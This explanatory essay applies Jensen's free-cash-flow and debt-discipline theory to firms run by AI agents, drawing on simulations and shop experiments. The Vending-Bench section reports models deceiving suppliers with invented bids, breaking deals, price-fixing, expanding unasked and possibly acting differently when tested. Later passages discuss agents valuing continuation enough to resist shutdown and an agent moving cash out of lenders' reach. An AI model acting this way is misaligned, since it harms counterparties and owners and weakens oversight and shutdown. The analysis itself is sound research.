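The method works by trial and error. The researchers write equations for how the firm earns money, what it costs to raise more from outside, and what the manager gains from each choice. They guess the unknown quantities, including the fraction of cash that the manager diverts. A computer then works out the manager's best decisions over many years of good and bad luck, and the researchers compare the simulated firms with real ones on measures such as average cash holdings and how much investment varies. They change the guesses and rerun the model until the simulated firms match the real ones as closely as possible, and the fraction diverted in the closest match is the estimate.

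Dasgupta and colleagues built a model of the same kind to estimate what a dollar of cash is worth. The central step is the manager's choice between keeping a dollar in the firm and paying it out. Suppose he owns 5% of the firm and would get a tenth of a cent in private benefits from keeping an extra dollar. If a dollar kept is worth 98 cents to shareholders, keeping it costs him 5% of the missing two cents, which is also a tenth of a cent. He will therefore keep cash up to the point where another dollar is worth only 98 cents to shareholders. With a 10% stake he would stop at 99 cents. In general,

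value of a dollar to shareholders = what it is worth outside the firm − (private benefit ÷ manager's share of ownership).

The first term on the right is $1 if the firm is paying out money. If the firm is raising money, the term also includes the cost of raising a dollar, because each dollar the firm keeps is one it doesn't have to raise.

Dasgupta and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar was worth $1.018 on average before managers took their private benefits and $1.005 after. Agency problems therefore cost shareholders a little over one cent per extra dollar, far less than the 58 cents that the original governance estimates seemed to imply for firms with the most takeover defenses.

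The estimate is small in large part because of the model's assumptions. If every manager weighs his choices perfectly, and the firm is either raising money or paying it out, the equation above keeps the value of a dollar close to one. The model also assumes the same rates of diversion and costs of finance for every firm, so it can't describe a badly run minority whose cash is worth much less. And it measures the loss on one more dollar, while shareholders often care about the loss on all the cash the firm already has.

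Researchers can also estimate only the faults they build into a model. In this one, managers take private benefits from cash. If real managers hold too much cash because they ignore it, or because bringing it home from abroad would mean paying tax, researchers using the model have to attribute that behavior to the causes it includes. The model leaves out managers who keep a bad plant open to avoid a quarrel.

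One of Dasgupta and colleagues' checks supports Jensen's view that competition limits waste. When they estimated the model around large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American industries to more foreign competition, they found that managers diverted significantly less cash after the cuts. They also found that a dollar was worth slightly more to shareholders at firms that already held a lot of cash, which is harder to fit to his theory.

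### What executives say

In a survey published in 2001, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American chief financial officers (CFOs) why their firms borrow. They received answers from 392 CFOs, about 9% of those they approached. One question asked how important it was to take on debt so that interest payments would commit a large part of the firm's cash flow and keep senior managers working efficiently. The average answer was well under 1 on a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). The CFOs cared most about financial flexibility, meaning the ability to pay for future projects without trouble, which is close to the opposite of tying up the firm's cash.

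Executives gave similar answers about dividends. In 2005 Alon Brav, Graham, Harvey and Roni Michaely published a survey of 384 financial executives and 23 longer interviews. They found little support for the idea that firms use payouts to discipline their own managers. In 2022 Graham reported that CFOs in later surveys still borrowed cautiously and cared most about flexibility.

CFOs are badly placed to confirm Jensen's theory, because saying that their firm borrows to prevent waste implies that its managers, themselves included, would otherwise waste money. Graham and Harvey noted that managers may not want to admit this, and that a low score might only mean that firms are unwilling to adopt Jensen's solution. The theory also doesn't require managers to want discipline, since in Jensen's main examples a raider or a buyout firm forced it on them.

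Surveys also record managers' reasons, while the theory is mostly about effects. In the 2005 interviews, executives described selling assets, laying off workers, borrowing heavily or passing up good projects to avoid cutting the dividend. They didn't think of the dividend as a constraint, but it acted as one, and like debt, it sometimes kept the firm from taking good projects. They treated share repurchases, by contrast, as a use for whatever was left after investment. On this evidence, a regular dividend constrains managers much more than a repurchase program does, whatever their reasons for starting either.

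The surveys rule out the version of the theory in which ordinary managers choose debt to commit themselves. Sealed Air's managers did this, but such managers must be rare.

### How much the theory explains now

Two 2025 retrospectives consider how well Jensen's argument holds up after four decades. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, stresses that the claim was narrow. Jensen never said that every public company should be heavily indebted, and he thought that ordinary public ownership still suited firms whose good projects cost more than the firms earned.

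Stulz also points out that firms can make debt more useful by managing their risks. The firm in the first worked example earned $100m in good years and $45m in bad ones, and heavy debt forced it to give up good projects in the bad years. If one year in four is bad, it earns $86.25m on average. Suppose it could lock in that amount every year, for instance by selling its oil in advance at a fixed price. It could then owe $46.25m a year in interest and always have exactly $40m for its good projects, with nothing left to waste. Few firms can remove risk so completely, but a firm with steadier cash flow can safely carry more debt.

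The other retrospective, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, is about payouts. Mature firms that distribute cash to shareholders, the kind Jensen worried about, now dominate the American stock market by both value and earnings. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, S&P 500 companies spent about $940bn on repurchases and about $630bn on dividends in 2024.

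Jensen may have been wrong about the typical manager. Firms now make most of their payouts through repurchases, the form that binds them least, and they do so without the threat of bankruptcy court. Alternatively, his theory may have changed how firms behave. In 1990 Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated that a chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Executives now receive much more of their pay in shares and options, and activist investors demand the payouts that raiders once demanded. Managers may return cash because these pressures make it in their interest to do so.

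The total paid out can't distinguish between these readings, since both predict that it would rise. In 2004, for example, Microsoft held $60.6bn in cash, and its excess cash relative to sales was greater than that of almost 95% of the firms in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample. Under pressure from investors, it announced a special dividend of $32bn and up to $30bn of repurchases, and its shares rose by 5.7% in after-hours trading. The rise suggests that investors had valued the cash at less than its full value while the company held it. But Microsoft gave up the cash without borrowing or facing a corporate raider.

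Firms have also been holding more cash while paying more out. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2006), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, found that the average American industrial firm's ratio of cash to assets more than doubled between 1980 and 2004, by which time the average firm could have repaid all its debt from its cash. Graham and Leary (2017), in *The Evolution of Corporate Cash*, traced the increase in the average entirely to newly listed firms. Existing firms' cash ratios had stayed flat or fallen. Newly listed firms tend to be young, with investment plans that exceed their income, so most of the extra cash was probably not free cash flow in Jensen's sense, even though the increase resembles the hoarding he warned about.

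Joan Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Martin Schmalz found that 42% of firms that paid out cash also raised outside money, mostly debt, in the same year. Most of the payouts were repurchases. A firm that borrows to buy back its shares does on a small scale what Phillips and Unocal did in the 1980s, except that its managers decide each year how much to borrow and can stop whenever they prefer to keep the cash.

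## What AI agents have done with money under their control

An AI agent can lose its owner's money for three reasons, and the accounts look the same in each case. If an agent running a shop spends $1,000 on candles that nobody buys, it may have misjudged what customers want, a customer may have talked it into the order, or it may favor something its owner doesn't, such as a bigger shop. Only the last is an agency cost of the kind Jensen described.

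Lack of skill should matter less as models improve, and owners can guard against manipulation by limiting what an agent may agree to with customers. Neither better models nor such limits would help much if the agent's aims differed from the owner's, and a more skilled agent might pursue its own aims more effectively. An agent's aims differ in this sense if it consistently picks outcomes its owner would reject, whether or not it has feelings.

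Unlike economists who study managers, researchers who study AI agents can read the reasoning a model wrote before each decision and run the same situation again. The written reasoning isn't fully reliable, because a model may write one reason and act on another, but the firms that won lawsuits left no comparable record.

### Eleven models as chief financial officer

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built EnterpriseArena, a simulation, and put eleven language models in charge of a company's finances. The company makes consumer loans and starts with $15m in cash, no debt, and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000. Each run lasts 132 months, and the economy follows its real path from 2015 to 2025, with the dates removed so the models can't recognize it. If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

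Each month the agent can make up to 20 requests for information, such as the bank balance or a cash flow forecast. It then takes one action: closing the books to produce accurate accounts, asking investors for money, or doing nothing. It therefore can't close the books and raise money in the same month. The model's conversation resets every month, and the agent can carry information forward only in a notepad.

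The agent can ask for debt or equity. Lenders are more likely to agree than equity investors, but the company must then pay interest and repay the loan. Each successful share sale multiplies the chance of the next one by 0.75, so after three sales the chance is 42% of what market conditions would otherwise allow. Lenders become more reluctant once debt passes half of equity, and they refuse at about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70–100% of the amount requested, one to six months later, so an agent that waits until the company is nearly out of cash usually asks too late.

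Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs lasted all 132 months, although the survival rates they list for the eleven models average 19%. Five models never survived. Two experienced finance professionals went through the same simulation, and both kept the company alive to the end. These are the averages for the professionals and seven of the models:

| Who ran the finances | Runs that survived | Months lasted | Money raised | Highest cash balance | Months with no action |
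|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 131 | $207.1m | $181.2m | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $92.4m | $100.2m | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $61.9m | $54.2m | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | $73.0m | $77.5m | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | $25.9m | $52.4m | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | $31.3m | $56.2m | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | $1.7m | $38.9m | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 38 | none | $38.8m | 93% |

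The professionals closed the books in most months and built up a large cash reserve in the first 20 months. Most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened for the company and the models had too little cash to survive.

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was one of the smallest. It requested money in 13.5% of months, or about 16 times in an average run, and only 24% of its requests succeeded. The professionals made requests much less often and succeeded 75% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's frequent requests seem to have made up for its poor timing. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model from the same family, never closed the books. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it kept making optimistic forecasts and first requested money in month 33, when the company had $261,000 left. The company went broke before any money could arrive.

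GPT-5.4 failed more passively. In its first month it correctly noted that lending was using up the company's cash, but it disregarded this after a forecast showed cash rising. The balance rose to $40.3m in month 24, then began to fall. By month 58 the company had $0.55m, but the model used an old figure and wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M". The company ran out of money a month later.

GPT-5.4's written reasoning suggests that it lacked skill, although its accounts alone would also fit the kind of manager Bertrand and Mullainathan described, who prefers a quiet life. Its goal was to protect the company's cash, but it had stopped checking the balance and wrongly concluded that it was succeeding.

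We can learn little about free cash flow theory from these results, because the agent can neither waste money nor return it to shareholders. It doesn't decide how much the company lends, and it can't pay a dividend or buy back shares. Its only financial decision is whether to bring in more cash.

The scoring also rewards the agent for piling up cash. The final score is five times the last year's revenue, plus the cash balance, minus $5,000 for each request for information. It does not deduct outstanding loans or the money shareholders put in. An agent that sells $50m of shares and leaves the money in the bank therefore adds $50m to its score, though by Jensen's reasoning it has created no value and has given managers more to waste.

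This effect is large in the professionals' results. On average they raised $207m, ended with $137m in cash and scored $152m, which implies final-year revenue of only about $3m. The cash reserve was useful when the economy worsened, as Myers and Majluf would expect, but shareholders of a real company with so little revenue would want most of the $137m back.

In early 2026, Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then recent models. There appear to be no published EnterpriseArena results for later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low survival rates may understate what current models can do.

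### A simulated vending business

Vending-Bench lets an agent decide how to spend simulated money. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, created it, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. The agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating prices, deciding what to stock, and handling late deliveries and refund requests. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

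TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that by August 2026 Claude Opus 5 held the record with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best model still makes less than a fifth of that. The gap mostly reflects a lack of skill, because an agent that can spend only on its own vending business and is scored only on money has little opportunity to waste a surplus.

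Opus 5 made some of its money dishonestly. TechRepublic reports that it invented rival bids to get better prices from suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. When Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines, Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and Kimi K3 once, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

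This is almost the reverse of the problem Jensen described, in which managers spent the owners' money on their own aims. Opus 5 cheated other people to make money for its owner. Such conduct might still hurt a real owner. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation. Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and a company's bank balance doesn't show the risk of prosecution. An owner who cares about that risk has different aims from an agent that looks only at the balance, which creates an agency cost in Jensen and Meckling's broad sense. Leaving the agent with less spare cash would do little to reduce that cost, because lying to a supplier takes no money.

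Opus 5 came closest to empire building when it moved into wholesaling, which nobody had asked it to do. TechFeed reports that it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had planned something similar, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Several lawsuit winners also entered new businesses, but Opus 5 and Fable 5 seem to have wanted control of the supply chain because it would raise their profits. An agent that kept expanding after working out that expansion loses money would be evidence for Jensen's theory.

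A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is in a test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than some earlier models but earned less. It turned down a price-fixing scheme as "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought it did so more to avoid penalties in the simulation than because it objected to the scheme. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's tests had found a lower rate of deceptive behavior in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. It is therefore uncertain whether these models would treat real suppliers better or worse than simulated ones.

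### Project Vend

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a vending machine as a real business in Anthropic's San Francisco office, selling custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees push it into steep discounts.

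The discounts are the clearest case of manipulation. When a manager builds an unprofitable factory, the money is lost, but a discount transfers money from the owner to the customer. Both reduce profit, so they are hard to tell apart in the accounts, but a record of the conversation shows who proposed the discount and how the agent came to accept it.

However, an agent can be manipulated and also have aims that differ from its owner's. Developers train models to be helpful to the people they talk to. If this leaves an agent with a general tendency to please customers at the owner's expense, customers who manipulate it are exploiting an aim it already had. The agent would then resemble the managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, who paid higher wages once they had less to fear from shareholders. One way to check is to see whether the agent gives discounts to customers who haven't asked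 for them.

The project later moved into the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, with a second agent as chief executive above the one that ran the kiosk. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The Journal reported that the kiosk gave the PlayStation away. A supervising agent won't help much with the monitoring that Jensen and Meckling described if people can persuade it as easily as the agent it supervises.

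Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by that month. The agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Newer models have since done much better in the simulation, but it includes fewer of the people who caused trouble in the offices. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* likewise notes that a simulated vending business can become profitable through persistent negotiation, while a real one also has to deal with customers who enjoy testing the agent.

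None of these businesses had free cash flow in Jensen's sense. They started with a small amount of working capital and had to spend it on stock to sell anything. The PlayStation and the fish were bad purchases, but the agents had no surplus they could have handed back instead.

### Andon Market

The closest case to a cash grant is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. It then gave $100,000 and a payment card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reported that Andon Labs let the agent "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

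Luna had about as much freedom over spending as a hired manager would. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post the agent wrote 13 days after the opening, lists the bank account, purchasing and hiring among the things it controls. Luna had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards that week without human approval. It contacted what it called the Board when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy.

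The grant still differs from a cash windfall. Blanchard and colleagues could compare each company's spending before and after its award, but Luna had no business before it received the money. Andon Labs had also already committed to the rent, so Luna could not have avoided that expense by deciding against a shop and returning the $100,000. Luna could, however, decide how much of the $100,000 to spend.

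The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026, first published in the New York Times) describes shelves full of candles. Luna, the AI agent running the shop, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also mishandled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The founders blamed much of this on Luna's poor memory.

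Luna's financial judgment was poor too. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna also calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month, to cover its expenses. Rent takes half of that, and one attendant working eight hours a day at $22 an hour would cost about $5,300 more. If the $500 refers to sales, the remaining $2,200 or so is too little to pay for the goods.

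Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reported in August that the shop had made sales but no profit and was still running on Sonnet 4.6. In September, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money. Nobody seems to have tried running the same shop with a stronger model, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the loss comes from lack of skill.

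There is less sign that people manipulated Luna than there was with the agent in Project Vend. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* reports that a customer tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and failed. Felix Johnson, one of the attendants Luna hired, negotiated his pay up from the $21 an hour it offered to $24, but a human employer might have agreed to that too.

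The firing that Stan describes is harder to classify. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and the company's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Forgetting the policy is a lack of skill, but the months of warnings could also reflect a tendency to avoid conflict, which a better memory wouldn't fix.

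Jensen assumed that shareholders want money, but Andon Labs says it opened the shop to learn what agents can and can't do, and it uses the results to improve its tests. Even a mistake, such as Luna ordering too many candles, is useful for that purpose. Johnson told Axios that the rent and running costs were covered for three years so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. If he was right, the owners told Luna to make a profit but were prepared to cover its losses. We can't infer much from this shop about how an agent would behave if its owners wanted the money back.

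Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs' account of its first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The orders look like mistakes, since buying unusable food serves no obvious aim the agent might have.

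Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café's revenue or more. This is a management expense that a human owner-manager could avoid by working unpaid, and it rises the more the agent deliberates. An agent that used far more computing than its decisions required would waste its owner's money in a way that has no close parallel in Jensen's examples, though there is no evidence that Mona does this.

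### Debt and required payments

None of these experiments varied how much debt the agent's business had or how much it was required to pay out. EnterpriseArena came closest, because its agents could borrow, but they chose how much. GLM-5 borrowed an average of $42.6m and survived 20% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B borrowed $21.8m and survived 80% of the time. This doesn't show that heavier debt hurt GLM-5, because an agent running out of money has more reason to borrow. Both professionals' companies survived, although the spread in their figures implies that one borrowed about $152m and the other nothing, assuming each went through the simulation once.

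Vending-Bench does have a required payment, a fee of $2 a day, and an agent goes bankrupt if it misses ten days. An agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days and go bankrupt soon after. An agent therefore has to act to survive, much as very heavy debt can force a manager who prefers a quiet life to act. But the fee is the same in every run, and at $730 a year, about 7% of Opus 5's final balance, it barely limits what a successful agent can spend.

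Researchers could test the theory directly in a simulation like EnterpriseArena if they let the agent invest in projects of known value and return money to shareholders, and stopped counting money raised from investors as a gain. They could then run the same model many times with and without a windfall, and with and without debt. This would provide a larger sample than the eleven firms Blanchard and colleagues studied, and the comparison group they lacked. However, the results from Vending-Bench suggest that a model may behave differently with real money than in a simulation.

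## Whether the conditions that made debt work hold in an AI-run firm

Interest payments on debt took cash away from company managers, and the threat of default gave them a reason to cut spending before the cash ran out. In the corporate record, both effects seem to have depended on six conditions.

| Condition | Evidence that it mattered at companies |
|---|---|
| The manager wants to keep control | Phillips, Unocal and Kroger borrowed heavily when raiders threatened them |
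| The manager has a personal stake | Safeway, which changed its managers' stakes, restructured more productively than Kroger |
| The manager would avoid the penalty | Executives described selling assets and laying off workers to avoid cutting a dividend |
| Cash is the resource that matters | The median recapitalized firm cut capital spending by 35% |
| Claimants can collect | Lenders can go to bankruptcy court, while shareholders have little recourse when managers cut a dividend |
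| The firm has few good projects | More debt went with slower growth at low-Q firms but not at high-Q firms |

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes an agent that picks, from the set A of actions open to it, the action with the highest expected payoff u. A promise or threat can change the agent's choice only if it changes A or u. An interest payment of $50m shrinks A for any agent, because the firm can no longer spend that money on anything else. The threat of losing the firm works through u, so it has no effect on an AI manager whose aims give no weight to keeping the firm.

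*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) divides the remedies for misbehaving AI agents in the same way. Owners can limit the outcomes an agent can bring about, or they can design incentives that lead it to choose the outcomes they want. Debt both limits human managers and gives them incentives, and the two effects are hard to separate because a manager pays the interest mainly to avoid default.

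### A manager who wants to keep control

Default matters to a manager only if he wants to go on running the firm. Su models this for AI agents that work for the same owner over a long time. An agent that keeps its side of the bargain gets a payoff of u_H in every period. An agent that breaks the bargain gets a larger payoff, u_L, once and nothing afterwards. If δ is the weight the agent puts on the next period relative to the current one, keeping the bargain is worth u_H/(1 − δ), so the agent keeps it when

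δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

Su applies the formula to effort, but it also works for debt. In the first worked example, a manager who pays $50m in interest has $10m a year left to spend as he likes. If he skipped the payment, he would have $60m to spend this year but would then lose the firm. If he cares only about this spending, he pays when δ, the weight he puts on next year relative to this year, is at least 50/60, or 83%.

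Most long-term goals would also give an AI manager a reason to pay its lenders. An agent told to increase a shop's profits can't do so after lenders take the shop. Bankruptcy ends a run of Vending-Bench, so even an agent whose only goal is a high final balance has a reason to pay the daily fee.

An AI manager's δ could also be close to zero. Its instructions may cover only one task or one quarter. The owner may also replace the model with a newer one before the loan falls due, so the model that spent the money would no longer be running the firm if the firm defaults.

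Owners can raise δ, for example by giving an agent a lasting role and a memory of past dealings, but they may regret it. Su warns that any mechanism that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal scholar's study of how far agency law and economics apply to AI, similarly argues that agents designed to value their own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

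The main reason not to rely on the threat of default is that the owners of an AI-run firm may be able to switch the agent off whenever they like. If they can, default adds little to their power over it. In Jensen's theory, shareholders needed lenders to threaten managers because they couldn't easily remove the managers themselves. Giving the agent a strong aim of keeping control of the firm would make the threat of default more effective, but it would also make the off switch less effective.

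### A personal stake

Companies give managers shares and bonuses so that they gain when the owners gain. Kolt doubts that this carries over to AI agents, which don't value money by default, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, agree that incentive pay has "no purchase" on an agent with no interests of its own. Such an agent can still fail its owner. In their example, an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly closes them without resolving them.

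Experiments on offers of money mostly support the doubters. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) had 23 models do eight tasks 20 times each. Economists use these tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table, to measure human effort. Offering the models money for correct answers made no detectable difference, though they had room to improve: on average they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles and 27% of the counting tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model rated its own motivation at 85 instead of 81 after an offer of money, but then did slightly worse.

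Su told a small model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. It solved 87% of 60 office tasks, compared with 90% under a neutral prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). Most of the tasks were too easy to reveal an effect. On the 15 harder ones, it solved eight with the threat and nine with the neutral prompt.

Su gave the harder tasks to a stronger model, with more room to think and a second attempt if it failed, and the model solved all 15. Su reads this as evidence that agents respond to resources but not to words. But switching to a stronger model is closer to hiring a better worker than to motivating the same one.

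The models couldn't receive or spend the money they were offered, and a model might respond differently to a bonus it could use. The tasks also measured effort over minutes, while Jensen's theory is about what managers do with surplus cash over years. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an owner can't create a stake just by describing one in a prompt, but much weaker evidence about an agent trained on financial results.

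*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) makes the opposing case. It assumes that an AI agent maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, because the companies that provide agents seek profit and may pass that aim on through design or training. If so, a well-written contract could align the agent with its user.

The same reasoning suggests a new way to waste money. A provider that charges for computing earns more when its agent runs longer, so an agent with the provider's aims would tend to spend a firm's surplus on running itself. Debt would limit that spending just as it limits a manager's acquisitions.

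The stake could also belong to the person who instructs the AI. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who hires a wealth manager, who in turn uses an AI system. The client steers the manager through pay, and the manager steers the AI through written instructions. If the human operator of an AI-run firm owned shares that he would lose in a default, debt would give him a reason to write careful instructions, but his stake would restrain the AI only as far as the instructions did.

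### A penalty the manager would avoid

Kolt describes how law and custom punish an agent who breaks his obligations. A principal can dismiss him, a court can fine or imprison him, and others can refuse to deal with him. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter an AI that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will nevertheless have to hold AI agents themselves accountable. To do so, the law would need to identify separate agents with stable, coherent goals and attribute actions to them. That is hard when many copies of one model run a firm together, because a penalty on one copy may not affect what the others do.

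An owner could instead write the penalty for bankruptcy into the agent's goal. EnterpriseArena did this, yet five of the eleven models always went bankrupt because they failed to predict it. Kolt notes that human agents often do harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do it through incompetence, which penalties don't cure.

Debt makes such mistakes more expensive. In the first worked example, debt was worth having unless more than about 59% of years were bad. Suppose that 30% of years are bad for reasons outside the firm, and that the agent's mistakes make half of the remaining years bad. Then 65% of years are bad, and debt costs the firm an average of about $2.6m a year more than it saves, before counting the costs of default. With a competent manager and the same 30% of bad years, debt would save about $12m a year.

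Owners might try to make up for a weak penalty by demanding more from the manager. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of reputation among AI agents that lack a lasting identity, raises the possibility that too much collateral could backfire, because the cost of posting it could use up the profit from honest work. The formula from Su's model implies the same for debt. If interest in the worked example rises from $50m to $58m, a manager who pays has only $2m left to spend as he likes, so he will pay only if he weights next year at 97% or more, up from 83%.

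### Cash as the resource that matters

The managers in Jensen's theory needed cash to do harm, because oil wells and acquisitions cost money. An AI manager also has to pay for stock, staff and the computing it runs on. If its firm has no spare cash, it can't rent more computing for any purpose. This limit is the strongest part of the case for debt, because it holds even if the AI has aims that no study of managers has measured.

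However, a shortage of cash limits only what an agent has to pay for. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an agent's authority as a combination of the data it can read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Paying interest removes none of these permissions. The Vending-Bench agents lied to suppliers and fixed prices without spending anything, and a manager who prefers a quiet life doesn't need cash for that either.

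Su's simulation of a personal assistant illustrates how much permissions can matter. Cutting the agent's authority from near the top of a five-level scale to the second-lowest level reduced the return on the resources it used by 75%. Raising its bonus by half changed the return by less than 2%. Su assumed how the agent would respond, so these figures are not evidence about real models.

An AI manager could also hold value in forms that lenders can't easily use. Suppose the firm in the worked example has $60m to spare in November and owes $50m in interest at the end of December. Its agent pays $30m in advance for a five-year computing contract. The firm can no longer pay the interest, but the agent can still use the computing capacity. A human manager could sink the money into a factory in the same way, but he would probably lose his job when the firm defaulted. Data and access to other companies'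 systems raise a similar problem, because a firm may pay for them once and keep using them.

Lenders' traditional remedy is to restrict spending between payments, as Sealed Air's bank did with capital spending. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a newer one, in which agents would deposit computing capacity as security and forfeit it if they break a contract or fail an audit. This would constrain even an agent with no dislike of penalties, since losing the capacity reduces what it can do. The proposal leaves the detailed design, including the size of the deposit, to later work.

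### Claimants able to collect

A lender can tell whether a firm has paid without understanding the firm's decisions. This matters more with an AI manager, because its decisions are harder to follow. Kolt expects monitoring to be costly when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can, and notes that some business decisions are difficult to evaluate at all. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) translates Jensen and Meckling's monitoring and bonding into records, explanations and constraints on what an AI agent may do. The agent's owner sees it only through such records, whereas a lender can check a bank statement to see whether $50m arrived on 31 December.

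Darapaneni and colleagues have a model of how much checking is worthwhile. Let a be the share of its actions that an agent takes without human review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors spread when unreviewed actions build on each other, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Giving the agent more freedom saves review costs but adds harm. The two effects balance where the slope of T is zero, at a = (c − h)/(2βh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5, the agent should take about 8% of its actions unreviewed if harm equals 80% of the cost of a review, and about 78% if harm equals only 30%.

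Debt can lower h by leaving the firm less cash to lose on an unreviewed purchase. Owners who take out most of the spare cash could review much less. Nobody has measured h or β for a real business, so the percentages show only the direction of the effect.

A fixed payment also helps where agents pass work to one another. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the owner intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. A payment that the whole firm owes limits every agent's spending even if the instruction to economize never reaches the last agent in the chain.

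In most cases lenders would know whom to sue. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026), a study of agents that pay through digital wallets, keeps a person or institution as the legal principal and leaves only the operation to software. Companies have also had little success blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

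Programmable payments of the kind Gong describes could transfer the lender's share out of the firm's account automatically, before the agent could spend it, so collection would not depend on the agent's motives. The payments could also be more frequent, which would limit how much of the lender's money was available to an agent able to commit a year's cash in an afternoon. A firm that owes $50m once a year may hold almost the whole sum just before the due date, while one that pays the same amount in daily installments never holds more than about $137,000 of the lender's money.

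Lenders are much less certain to collect when no ordinary company stands behind the agents. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap": existing technical protocols can confirm that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or who owns the data and other things it produces. A lender can't easily seize an asset whose owner is in doubt. An agent without a lasting identity could also escape its debts by abandoning its name, a problem that *Tempting the Agent* addresses.

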